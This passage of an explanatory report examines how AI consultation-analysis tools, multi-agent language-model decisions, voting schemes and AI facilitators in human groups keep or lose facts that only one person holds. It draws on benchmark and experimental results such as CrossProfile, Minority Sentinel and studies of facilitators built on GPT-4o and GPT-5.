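| Driving test bookings | 25,600 | 64 | 100% |
| National transport strategy | 2,300 | 15 | 84% |
| Net zero ports | 34 | 10 | 100% |

The ports result is the most informative because the team read all 34 replies and had nothing to add. But so few replies are easy for a model or a person to read. The driving test result is much less informative because officials read only a random sample of the replies, so they could add a missing point only if it was in the sample.

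### How likely a sample is to contain a rare point

If a fraction q of all replies contain a point, and officials read s replies chosen at random, the chance that they see the point at least once has the same form as the chance that a fact with several holders comes up:

P(seen) = 1 − (1 − q)ˢ

If 5% of replies raise a theme, a random sample of 59 replies has a 95% chance of including it. The table gives the chances for a consultation with 5,000 replies.

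| Replies that contain the point | Officials read 59 | Officials read 120 | Officials read 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (5%) | 95% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 50 (1%) | 45% | 70% | 87% |
| 5 (0.1%) | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| 1 (0.02%) | 1% | 2% | 4% |

CAT includes a calculator for working out how many replies officials should read. It assumes that every main theme appears in at least 5% of replies, and for 5,000 replies and 15 themes it recommends reading 120. If the themes appear independently of one another, a sample of that size has a 97% chance of including all 15. A sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including any given theme, but only a 47% chance of including them all. Reading 120 replies is sensible for finding common themes, but it gives officials only a 2% chance of reading the builder's reply.

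This is why the recall for golden insights can look excellent even if CAT misses many of them. Suppose that 100 relevant points each appear in only one of 5,000 replies, and that CAT finds 60 of them. Officials who read 120 replies would find about one of the 40 missing points and add it to the list. The measured recall would then be 60 out of 61, or 98%, when the true figure is 60%.

Officials could avoid the problem by reading everything, but the review takes one to five hours per 100 replies. At that rate, 5,000 replies to a single question would take 50 to 250 hours, and the tool would save little work. It would be quicker to plant a fact in one reply and check whether it reaches the list. DSIT could do this with a small change to its earlier test of Consult, which used artificial replies with known themes. DSIT reports that the themes represented the data well and that spelling mistakes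 did little harm, but it gives no figure for rare points.

### Why agreement scores miss a lost fact

Tests of Consult mostly measure whether the tool assigns the same themes to a reply as a person does. The usual score, F1, combines recall with precision, the share of the tool's themes that the person also chose:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a reviewer finds two themes in a reply and Consult finds only one of them, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The final score is the average over all replies, which was 0.76 in the Scottish evaluation.

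The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a larger test by the government team that builds the tool. The test used a consultation on disability benefits with 17 questions, and 125 people reviewed Consult's labels. Consult's average F1 score against a single reviewer was 0.816, while two reviewers compared with each other scored 0.710. This doesn't show that Consult is better than a person, because every reviewer started from Consult's labels and changed some of them. The first score reflects one person's changes and the second reflects two people's, so the second would tend to be lower in any case.

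Even a perfectly fair F1 score would be almost useless for detecting the loss of a single fact. If Consult got the builder's reply completely wrong and the other 4,999 exactly right, the average would be only 0.0002 below a perfect score. A correct label can lose the fact too, because a council that sees only "access to the building" won't learn that the landlord has offered to pay.

The other checks in this evaluation also concern common themes. One compared how Consult and the reviewers ranked themes by frequency, leaving out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of replies. The ranks differed by half a place on average. In another check, reviewers could choose "None of the above" when a reply made a point that no theme covered. They did so for 4.5% of replies, which the Incubator for AI takes as reassurance that no common theme was missing. That is a fair conclusion, but it leaves about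 3,200 of the 70,738 replies in this part of the test, and some of those might contain information that nobody else gave.

Both tools keep all the original replies. Officials can open them in Consult's dashboard, and CAT identifies which replies support each golden insight. A unique fact is therefore easy to find once it is on the list. Otherwise, an official would have to open the right reply by chance or already know what to search for.

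### Comparison with human analysts

Human analysts miss rare points too. They usually read some of the replies to make a list of themes, then use that list to label the rest. The Department for Transport recommends reading 100 to 200 replies for the first step. If analysts read 200 out of 5,000, the builder's reply has a 4% chance of being among them. CAT and Consult use every reply at this step, so they would do worse than that only if they included fewer than 4% of isolated points in their themes.

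Analysts get another chance to notice points that don't fit the list when they label the remaining replies, and they seem to be better at this than Consult. The Scottish staff used "Other" about 17 times as often as the tool did. But in some very large consultations, nobody reads every reply. People also make mistakes in repetitive work. In one of DSIT's tests, two policy advisers made procedural errors in 29 of 1,200 replies, such as skipping a reply or putting a label in the wrong place.

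AI tools are probably an improvement on analysts who read only a sample of replies. It is unclear whether they are better than analysts who read everything, because no published test has compared the two on points that appear in a single reply. The kind of error may also differ. A random sample is as likely to miss a point supporting one option as a point supporting another, but a model may repeatedly miss the same kind of point.

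### Letting contributors correct the draft

The builder is the person most likely to notice that a summary has left out the landlord's offer. In CAT and Consult, officials check the themes, and they may never have read the builder's reply. The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's system for writing statements of common ground, instead shows contributors a draft and asks them to criticize it.

A round of criticism can make a group statement much more likely to include a fact that one person contributed. Suppose the first draft includes the fact with probability k. If the draft omits it, the contributor objects with probability c, and the revision then adds it with probability r. The final statement includes the fact with probability k + (1 − k) × c × r. With k = 0.4, c = 0.7 and r = 0.8, this is 0.74, almost double the 0.4 chance without criticism.

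In the original study of the system, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), 5,734 participants discussed political and social questions in small groups. They found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), they preferred the AI's statement more than 56% of the time.

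The study also measured how much influence dissenters had. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, explain the method. A program turned every opinion and the winning statement into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A regression then estimated the mixture of opinions that best predicted the statement:

statement ≈ w₁ × opinion₁ + w₂ × opinion₂ + … + wₙ × opinionₙ

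The weights w show how much each person's opinion contributed. The minority was the people on the less popular side of the question. In a group of five with one dissenter, that person's proportional weight would be 20%. In this analysis, minorities had proportional weight in the first statements and extra weight in the revised ones, perhaps because people who disliked the draft had more to criticize.

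This is the best evidence that an AI summary doesn't have to neglect minorities, though it doesn't show that the summary keeps their facts. Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because a good compromise often contains ideas that were in nobody's original opinion. They also say that the original design prioritized combining opinions fairly and set aside the quality of the information in them.

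Chooi and colleagues point out that the minority's influence was an average over many groups, so it isn't guaranteed in any particular group. The system uses a voting rule called the Schulze method to pick a winner from 16 candidate statements. The rule can choose a statement that a small majority slightly prefers, even if the minority strongly objects. In Chooi and colleagues' tests with simulated voters, it sometimes picked statements that were poor common ground.

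They propose a minimum standard called the proportional veto core. A group that makes up 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer the same 70% of the alternatives to it. More precisely, a group T out of n voters can block a statement if its members all prefer a share of the alternatives larger than

1 − |T|/n + ε

where |T| is the number of people in the group and ε is a small allowance for error. Language models that wrote a compromise directly usually came close to meeting the standard, but did much worse when they were poorly matched to the population.

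The standard protects a lone dissenter in a small group but not in a large one. With five voters, 16 statements and ε = 0, one person can block any of their three least favourite statements, because each ranks below at least 13 others on their list. With 5,000 voters, one person can block a statement only if they prefer more than 99.98% of the alternatives to it. That is impossible with 16 statements, since even the lowest-ranked one is below only 15 of the 16, or 94%. This is reasonable for opinions, since one voter in 5,000 shouldn't have much power. It would be a poor rule for facts, because the landlord's offer is equally useful to the council however many people reply.

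*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes a more basic objection from Volpe (2025), that a system optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. In the clinic consultation, people might readily agree on a statement that the new clinic should be affordable and easy to reach, but that statement would leave out the information the council most needs.

The experiments used groups of at most five, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that larger groups might get short, bland statements. For 1,000 residents, they suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. The builder could easily correct an omission at the first table, with only nine other people. But the fact could disappear again at either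 of the next two levels, and by the last one the builder's criticism would be one of up to 1,000.

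## How an AI decision maker weighs facts by the number of people who stated them

A fact can come up in the discussion and be recorded in the notes, yet still not influence the decision. In human groups, a fact counts for more if more members knew it beforehand. Language models show a similar pattern when their notes list who stated each fact. The best evidence comes from CrossProfile, a benchmark that Imel and colleagues published in October 2026. It changes who holds each fact but keeps the wording of the facts the same.

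They built it because HiddenBench can't separate rare facts from useful ones, since its unique facts never mislead. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was right 91% of the time when its notes contained only the unique facts and 6% of the time when they contained only the shared ones. A program that always kept the rarest facts would score very well on HiddenBench, no matter how badly it did when rare facts supported the wrong answer.

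### Choosing a scanner supplier

In one of the 60 CrossProfile decisions, a hospital panel chooses between three scanner suppliers: Ostrava, Hallum and Brightline. Price, electrical safety and repair response matter equally. The decision involves 12 facts.

| Fact | Type | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrava's price is about 8% below the other bids | Support | Ostrava +1 |
| Ostrava passed every leakage test in its last audit | Support | Ostrava +1 |
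| Ostrava's engineers reach any ward within four hours | Support | Ostrava +1 |
| Hallum took nine days to answer urgent repair calls | Support | Hallum −1 |
| Hallum's invoices rose 11% after the first year | Support | Hallum −1 |
| Hallum passed every electrical safety inspection | Decoy | Hallum +1 |
| Hallum's engineers reached 90% of repair calls within two hours | Decoy | Hallum +1 |
| One batch of Ostrava scanners failed a leakage test | Decoy | Ostrava −1 |
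| Four facts about an apprenticeship scheme, a flooded office, large-print manuals and a logo | Irrelevant | 0 |

Ostrava scores 2 and the other two score 0, so Ostrava is the right answer and Hallum is the decoy. The scoring is somewhat artificial, since Hallum's engineers usually arrive within two hours and Ostrava's within four, and a panel could reasonably prefer Hallum on repairs. The models weren't given the scoring rule, which may be one reason they made mistakes even with all the facts.

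In each task, the five support facts are either all shared among the four agents or all unique, meaning that only one agent holds each fact. The same is true of the decoy facts and the irrelevant facts. That gives 2³ = 8 ownership patterns for each decision, and 480 tasks in total. A task is a classic hidden profile when the support facts are unique and the decoy facts are shared.

The agents follow a script and state everything they know. A rule then determines what goes into the notes, and the model decides from the notes alone. In the main test, the notes have room for about 60% of the material. The table shows how often the model chose correctly, averaged over all eight patterns.

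| Rule | What goes into the notes | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest first | Facts that the fewest agents stated | 64.0% | 63.0% |
| First mentioned | Facts in the order they came up | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| Random | Facts in random order | 64.5% | 63.4% |
| Relevant first | Facts that the model thinks concern the criteria, the rarest of them first | 72.6% | 74.6% |
| Written summary | The model's own summary, with an instruction to keep every distinct piece of evidence | 72.0% | 58.7% |
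| All facts | Everything, with no limit | 73.1% | 72.6% |
| No notes | Nothing | 42.2% | 30.6% |

On average, keeping the rarest facts is no better than picking facts at random, but the results differ greatly between the patterns, as Qwen's show.

| Support | Decoy | Irrelevant | Rarest first | First mentioned | Random | Relevant first | Summary | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
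| Shared | Shared | Shared | 67% | 67% | 60% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Shared | Shared | Unique | 58% | 66% | 62% | 69% | 82% | 75% |
| Shared | Unique | Shared | 35% | 92% | 72% | 73% | 86% | 89% |
| Shared | Unique | Unique | 22% | 96% | 76% | 67% | 91% | 91% |
| Unique | Shared | Shared | 92% | 14% | 59% | 75% | 47% | 51% |
| Unique | Shared | Unique | 97% | 26% | 54% | 74% | 56% | 54% |
| Unique | Unique | Shared | 72% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 71% | 75% |
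| Unique | Unique | Unique | 69% | 70% | 69% | 69% | 71% | 70% |

With rarest-first notes, Llama's accuracy was 90% to 97% in the hidden profiles and 18% to 40% in the patterns where ownership of the facts was reversed. Keeping the first facts mentioned had the opposite effect, because the first speaker stated every shared fact. Results for two newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also depended heavily on who held the decoy facts. The advantage of rarest-first over random selection was 28 to 31 points greater when those facts were shared than when they were unique.

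In the scanner decision, Ostrava's lead over Hallum is the number of support facts in the notes minus the number of decoy facts. When the notes contain all the facts, the lead is 5 − 3 = 2. In the hidden profile with unique irrelevant facts, rarest-first notes contain all five support facts, the four irrelevant ones and no decoy facts, so the lead is 5. When only the support facts are shared, the decoy and irrelevant facts go in first and leave room for just one or two support facts, so Hallum leads by one or two points.

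Accuracy followed this balance closely. Qwen and Llama chose the right option 10% to 14% of the time when it trailed by two points, 76% when it led by two, and 96% when it led by four or more. Once Imel and colleagues accounted for the balance, the rule that had picked the facts made no detectable difference to accuracy.

In hidden profiles, Qwen did far better with the rarest-first notes than with the full list (97% against 54%) because the notes left out every true point in the decoy's favour. Nobody making a real decision would know in advance to leave those points out, so this result doesn't mean that rarest-first produces good notes.

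### Why a perfect relevance filter also fails

An alternative to rarest-first is to keep facts about price, safety or repairs and drop those about the logo and the apprenticeship scheme. In the hidden profile with unique irrelevant facts, this rule was 20 to 32 points less accurate than rarest-first on the three models that ran it. The loss was still 23 to 31 points when the researchers used their own labels, which sorted every fact correctly, so mistakes by the filter did not cause it.

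A perfect relevance filter keeps the decoy facts because they are relevant. Hallum's inspection record is about electrical safety, and a filter could reject it only if it were given the right answer, Ostrava, in advance. Qwen's relevance-first notes contained an average of 4.4 support facts and 1.9 decoy facts, a lead of about 2.5 points. The irrelevant facts in the rarest-first notes did little harm, and they took up space that decoy facts might have filled.

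This comparison makes relevance-first look worse than it is, because rarest-first benefits from the one-sided notes in this pattern. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 67% and 77% across all eight patterns with relevance-first, but ranged from 22% to 97% with rarest-first. Imel and colleagues consider neither rule a safe default. Still, someone who doesn't know which facts are misleading would probably do better with relevance-first.

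The filter's more practical weakness is that small models are worse at recognizing relevant facts that count against an option than those that favour it. Qwen recognized 77% of the favourable facts but only 48% of the unfavourable ones, and Llama recognized 95% and 71%. A filter like this could drop Hallum's nine-day delay and keep its inspection record. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recognized 99% of relevant facts overall, so better models may not have this problem.

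### The effect of holder tags

Each line in these notes begins with a holder tag, which lists the agents who stated the fact. A model that had all the facts and ignored both the tags and the order of the lines would do equally well in every pattern. The table shows the results for the hidden profile with unique irrelevant facts when the researchers kept the lines in the same order but removed the tags or shuffled them among the facts.

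| Model, with all facts in the notes | Correct tags | Shuffled tags | No tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 67% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 68% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73% | not tested | 97% |

The models gave extra weight to facts with more names beside them. In the scanner decision, each of the five support facts has one name and each of the three decoy facts has four. If a model weighs a four-name fact v times as much as a one-name fact, Ostrava's lead is 5 − 3v, so Hallum wins when v is more than 1.67. A model that weighed facts by counting names (v = 4) would put Hallum ahead by seven points.

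When the support facts are shared, Ostrava's lead is 5v − 3, so the extra weight on shared facts helps. Removing the tags lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points in tasks with shared support facts and unique decoys.

The tags explain only part of the difference. Without them, Qwen and Llama were still about 7 points more accurate when the support facts were shared, perhaps because shared facts tended to come earlier in the notes. A model could also reasonably have interpreted four names in a tag as four people confirming the same fact. Its instructions defined a tag as a list of the participants who stated a fact, but didn't mention that the researchers had given the shared facts to everyone.

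Imel and colleagues never measured whether the written summaries kept shared facts more often than unique ones, but the accuracy figures offer a hint.

| Notes given to Qwen | Support unique, decoys shared | Support shared, decoys unique |
|---|---|---|
| All facts, no tags | 69% | about 80% |
| Written summary | 56% | 91% |

The researchers asked for plain text that stated each point once, so the summaries probably had no tags. Yet the summaries favoured the shared side more than an untagged list did. They may have included a higher proportion of the shared facts than of the unshared ones, or contained statements that several agents agreed on the shared facts. The researchers plan to release the summaries, so someone could count the facts and find out.

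Qwen and Llama are small models from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is much newer, but the researchers ran it with reasoning turned off. It weighed the facts almost perfectly without tags but was still misled when tags were present. There seem to be no CrossProfile results for the leading models of late 2026.

### When more names should count for more

A fact should get more weight when more people observed or remembered it independently, but not when they all read it in the same brochure. Even for independent memories, the increase should be small. At the error rate of the students in the checklist experiment, a fact that four people recalled should get about 1.35 times the weight of a fact that one person recalled, which is too little to put Hallum ahead.

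Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how strongly agreement supports an answer when reports are partly independent. In their test, one source gives three reports on a yes-or-no question, each with a 65% chance of being right. Dependence is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, and three agreeing reports provide as much evidence as w independent ones, the odds that the three reports are right are (0.65/0.35)ʷ.

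| Dependence | Value of three agreeing reports (w) | Chance that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 65% |

Agreement loses its value quickly. At a dependence of only 0.3, the second and third reports together add less than one independent report would.

The researchers told the models how dependent and how reliable each report was. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave agreeing reports almost exactly the right weight. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model with its reasoning turned off, gave them too much, counting three copies as 2.9 reports. GPT-6 Luna gave them too little. The best models can do this calculation, but meeting notes rarely record how dependent the speakers are.

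Telling a model to count each source only once is risky. Opus and Sol followed that instruction exactly, even when the reports were independent and they should have counted all three. Their probabilities had been almost perfect before the instruction, which moved them about 21 percentage points from the correct value on a typical question.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models with news reports instead of exact probabilities. It used 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no information beyond the reports. The table shows the share of these claims that each model accepted as true.

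| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The three copies came from different outlets. When one outlet published all three instead, Llama accepted none of the claims. So it was responding to the number of outlet names rather than the repetition, which resembles the effect of holder tags. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account but overcorrected, because three copies of a report are at least as strong evidence as the single report, which it had accepted 64% of the time. When it could also answer "unsure", it gave that answer for every claim with the note.

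People make similar mistakes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites several experiments in which people treated agreement between related sources as independent confirmation, an error it calls correlation neglect. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could reverse 13 open models' preferences for more credible sources, according to *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026).

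More recent models differ widely in how much the independence of evidence affects their choices. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports and varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence. This changed the choices of GPT-5.4 by 70 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7 by 55, Grok 4.3 by 18 and GPT-6 Sol by less than one. GPT-6 Sol always sided with the source that had the better record, which may be why independence had so little effect on it. The questions had no correct answer, so a larger effect isn't necessarily better.

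A model that recognizes a warning sign may still not act on it. All four of those models could nearly always identify the source with the better record, but when the researchers swapped the two sources' records, GPT-5.4's choices changed by only 6 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 100. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found an even larger gap between recognizing and acting in logic problems, where models correctly rejected a suggested answer when asked to check it but adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. Adding "all three read the same brochure" to the notes may therefore not be enough to change a model's decision.

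### Discussions without a script

CrossProfile's script guarantees that every fact is mentioned. Imel and colleagues also let agents discuss the 65 HiddenBench tasks freely for two rounds, then had the same model decide from different kinds of notes.

| Basis for the decision | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the group | 24% | 32% | 25% |
| Full transcript | 22% | 34% | 26% |
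| No notes | 34% | 37% | 36% |
| All facts | 70% | 62% | 90% |

Most of these tasks have three options, so a model without notes does about as well as random guessing. Qwen and DeepSeek did worse than that after reading the whole discussion, apparently because the transcripts contained plenty of support for the decoy and too few of the facts against it. Llama's three-point difference could easily be chance.

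A text search found that agents stated at most 2.4% of their unique facts in full. They probably disclosed far more, because the search would miss paraphrases and the agents had only a sentence or two per message. But the decisions suggest that the most important information was often missing.

With so little information available, the rule for choosing the notes made little difference. It mattered again for Llama when the researchers told the agents to state their observations before recommending an option. That instruction raised Llama's accuracy from the full transcript by 31 points. Averaged over three note lengths, its accuracy was 57% with rarest-first notes, 53% with written summaries and 23% with first-mentioned facts. The instruction made no detectable difference for Qwen.

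### What a vote throws away

Many systems skip the notes and let the agents vote. A vote gives every agent's answer the same weight, regardless of the reasons for it. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a team of AI specialists that examined a brain scan. The radiology agent correctly reported enlarged ventricles, the cardiology and internal medicine agents called them normal, and the team answered "normal" by two to one. The correct observation was still in the record, but no agent checked the image again.

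In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 test questions. The models split two to one on 686 of them, and the lone dissenter was right in 175 of those, or 25.5%. That share ranged from 14% on questions about pronoun reference to 47% on questions about general common sense. Majority voting got 74.3% of all the questions right. Siding with the dissenter only when the dissenter was right would have raised that to 84.3%.

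| Method for the 686 split votes | Wrong majorities corrected | Right majorities overturned | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| A small statistical classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The classifier uses features of the debate, such as how many endorsements each side received and whether the dissenter introduced new arguments. Its gain is probably a little overstated, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each set of questions using the same debates they scored. With one cut-off for all six sets, the gain was 1.1 points.

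GPT-4o did worse than a simple count even though it had the full arguments. He et al. suspect that it tends to miss the same things the debaters miss. A more structured reading seems to help. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes AgentAuditor, which checks the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers. When only a minority was right, AgentAuditor found the correct answer 65% of the time on school mathematics problems and 82% on competition problems. A majority vote is always wrong in these cases. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor agreed with it 97% and 92% of the time, respectively.

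### Weighting answers without reading the reasons

A vote can also improve if some agents count for more than others. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, show that the best weight for an agent with accuracy x, on a question with two options, is

weight = ln(x / (1 − x))

provided that the agents' errors are independent. Suppose that one agent is right 90% of the time and two others are right 70% and 60% of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. If the first agent disagrees with the other two, it wins by 2.20 to 1.26, and it has a 72% chance of being right.

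Usually nobody knows how accurate the agents are. But a program can measure how often they agree with each other over many questions, and use that to predict each agent's answer from the others' answers. In an example from the paper, agents 1 and 2 are always right, and agents 3 and 4 guess at random between A and B. On one question the right answer is A but agents 3 and 4 both guess B, so a majority vote is tied.

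An older method, designed for human crowds, picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than predicted. Agent 2's answer implies a 100% chance that agent 1 will say A. Agents 3 and 4 are guessing, so their answers give no information and each implies a 50% chance. The average prediction for agent 1 is therefore (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67. The average is also 0.67 for agent 2, and it is 0.5 for each of agents 3 and 4. These add up to 2.33 predicted votes for A. Because A received only two, the method wrongly picks B.

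Ai and colleagues reverse the prediction by asking how many votes A would get if each of the other agents had given the opposite answer. Agent 2's opposite answer would then imply that agent 1 will never say A, so the average prediction for agent 1 falls to (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33.

| Method | Predicted votes for A | Actual votes for A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular | 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.33 | 2 | B |
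| Reversed prediction | 0.33 + 0.33 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.67 | 2 | A |

Across all questions of this kind, the older method is right 75% of the time, majority voting 87.5% and the reversed method 100%. The older method relies on crowds underestimating how many people know the right answer, and Ai and colleagues argue that language models have less of this bias.

The reversed method works because two agents who agree more often than chance are probably both accurate. But if they agree because one copies the other, or because they learned the same mistakes in training, the method could overestimate their accuracy. In practice the benefits have been modest. With four models from different companies, weights based on estimated accuracy raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 89.3% to 90.4%. On questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong answer, the score rose from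 17.2% to 24.8%. Scores also improved with eight models, including pairs from the same family whose errors were likely to be related.

None of these weights would help the clinic committee, because all its members would vote for Park Street and there would be no dissenting view for a classifier or an auditor to preserve. A program that reads the members' reasons could choose Mill Road, but only if those reasons include the landlord's offer and the other unique facts.

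## AI facilitators in live human groups

A program can consider the landlord's offer only if the accountant mentions it. An AI facilitator that has no information about the offer might still bring it out by detecting that the accountant has said little and asking what else the accountant has found out. Two large randomized experiments have tested such facilitators in human groups. In one, the groups shared more facts but made no better decisions. In the other, the success rate rose from about a third to more than half.

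### More facts but no better decisions

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event by text chat. Each member could read 14 or 15 of the 30 facts about three invented cities throughout the discussion. If a good point counts as +1 and a bad point as −1, Eldoron scores 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But five of Eldoron's seven good points were facts that only one member had, and Myloria looked best on every member's own facts.

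Alsobay and colleagues gave some groups no help. They reminded others once that people might have different information and should share it. The remaining groups had a facilitator, either an extra participant or OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed both kinds of facilitator to make sure that everyone shared what they knew and to keep a scoreboard of pros and cons. GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it.

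| | No help | One reminder | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts mentioned, compared with no help | | +1.3 | +0.4 | +2.9 |
| Every member added at least one fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Only GPT-4o raised the number of facts significantly. The increase seems to have come from quiet members, since the top contributor added no more than in other groups. GPT-4o addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

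The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, GPT-4o's effect on the success rate is between a fall of 23 percentage points and a rise of 6, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

The result was disappointing partly because the extra facts hardly changed which city the evidence favoured. The count covers all 30 facts, including shared ones and ones about Cragnio, and the published averages don't separate out the unique facts. But the bigger loss came after the facts were mentioned. Of all the groups with GPT-4o, 63% mentioned facts that favoured Eldoron on balance, but only 23% chose it.

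### Extra weight for the decoy

To see how groups used the facts, Alsobay and colleagues calculated each city's score from the facts that came up in each discussion. They then estimated how these scores predicted the choice between Eldoron and Myloria:

ln(P(Eldoron) / P(Myloria)) = 0.395 × E − 0.734 × M + 0.054 × C

E, M and C are the scores for Eldoron, Myloria and Cragnio. The result is positive when Eldoron is the more likely choice and negative when Myloria is. One point for Myloria counts about 1.9 times as much as one point for Eldoron.

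Suppose the facts mentioned give Eldoron 3 points, Myloria 2 and Cragnio none. The formula gives 1.19 − 1.47 = −0.28, so the group is more likely to choose Myloria even though Eldoron is ahead. Eldoron would need about 3.7 points for an even chance.

All five members initially favoured Myloria, so preference-consistent evaluation could explain the extra weight. The formula describes only an association, so it doesn't prove this explanation. Groups that already liked Myloria may also have mentioned more of its good points.

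If every fact had come up, the scores would have been 6, 2 and 0, and the formula would have made Eldoron about 2.5 times as likely as Myloria. Sharing every fact might therefore have overcome the bias, but few groups came close to doing so.

### A facilitator that decides when to speak

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose a professor from three candidates. Each candidate had ratings of average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. All three members saw four of the attributes, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The instructions defined the right candidate as the one with the most ratings of exceptional. Candidate A had four, and B and C had three each.

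The facilitator ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. It did not have the ratings, but its instructions listed which attributes each member had seen, so it could ask the right person about funding. It worked in four steps.

1. Every ten seconds, the system checks the chat for new messages.
2. If there is one, GPT-5 scores three possible responses from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment.
3. If the highest score is above 70, GPT-5 writes that response in fewer than 75 words. Otherwise it stays silent.
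4. If someone posts while GPT-5 is scoring or writing, the system discards the response and starts again.

The three responses are a summary, a nudge and a devil's advocate message, which argues against the option the group seems to be settling on. A summary scores higher when members discuss several topics at once or repeat themselves. A nudge scores higher when someone has been silent for eight to ten messages, or has spoken only in general terms. A devil's advocate message scores higher when all three members agree quickly and nobody objects. Each response scores lower if the group has just received one of the same kind.

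In the clinic committee, for example, the doctor and the surveyor might discuss the car park while the accountant says nothing. A summary might then score 45, a nudge 85 and a devil's advocate message 30, so the facilitator would nudge the accountant.

Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for candidate A. With one, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, and the figure was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

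### Public and private messages

In the private version, each member had a separate assistant whose messages only that member could see. The assistant's instructions covered only the attributes that member had seen. The table compares both versions with groups that had no facilitator.

| | Private messages | Public messages |
|---|---|---|
| Unique facts about candidate A that came up (1.7 of 6 without a facilitator) | 1.9, not significant | 2.3 |
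| Repetition of shared facts | 52% less | 38% less, not significant |
| Members' messages agreeing on a candidate | 57% more | 59% more |
| Members' messages about how to decide | 19% more, not significant | 54% more |

When Córdova and colleagues compared the public and private versions directly, the differences in unique facts and repetition were not statistically significant. The results therefore don't establish that public messages are better at drawing out unique facts or private ones at reducing repetition.

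People preferred the public facilitator, rating it better on seven of eight questions. Some members with private assistants disliked not knowing what the others had been told. Private messages may still suit some purposes. Córdova and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Do, Kong and colleagues found private nudges worked better than public ones. Some participants in the city experiment also felt singled out when GPT-4o called on them in front of everyone.

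### How much of the improvement was agreement

In the hiring experiment, a group succeeded only if all three members voted for A. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. The published odds ratios, 4.11 and 4.75, imply the following numbers.

| | No facilitator | Private messages | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
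| Unanimous for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| **Unanimous groups that were right** | 65% | 70% | 68% |

When groups agreed, they were right about as often with a facilitator as without one. Nearly all the improvement came from groups that would otherwise have ended with a split vote.

The improvement might have been much smaller if a majority had been enough, as it was in the city experiment. If two of the three members voted for A in two thirds of the split groups, the success rate under a majority rule would have been 66% without a facilitator and about 69% with one. If no split group had a majority for A, the improvement would still be 24 points. Counting the individual votes would settle this without a new experiment.

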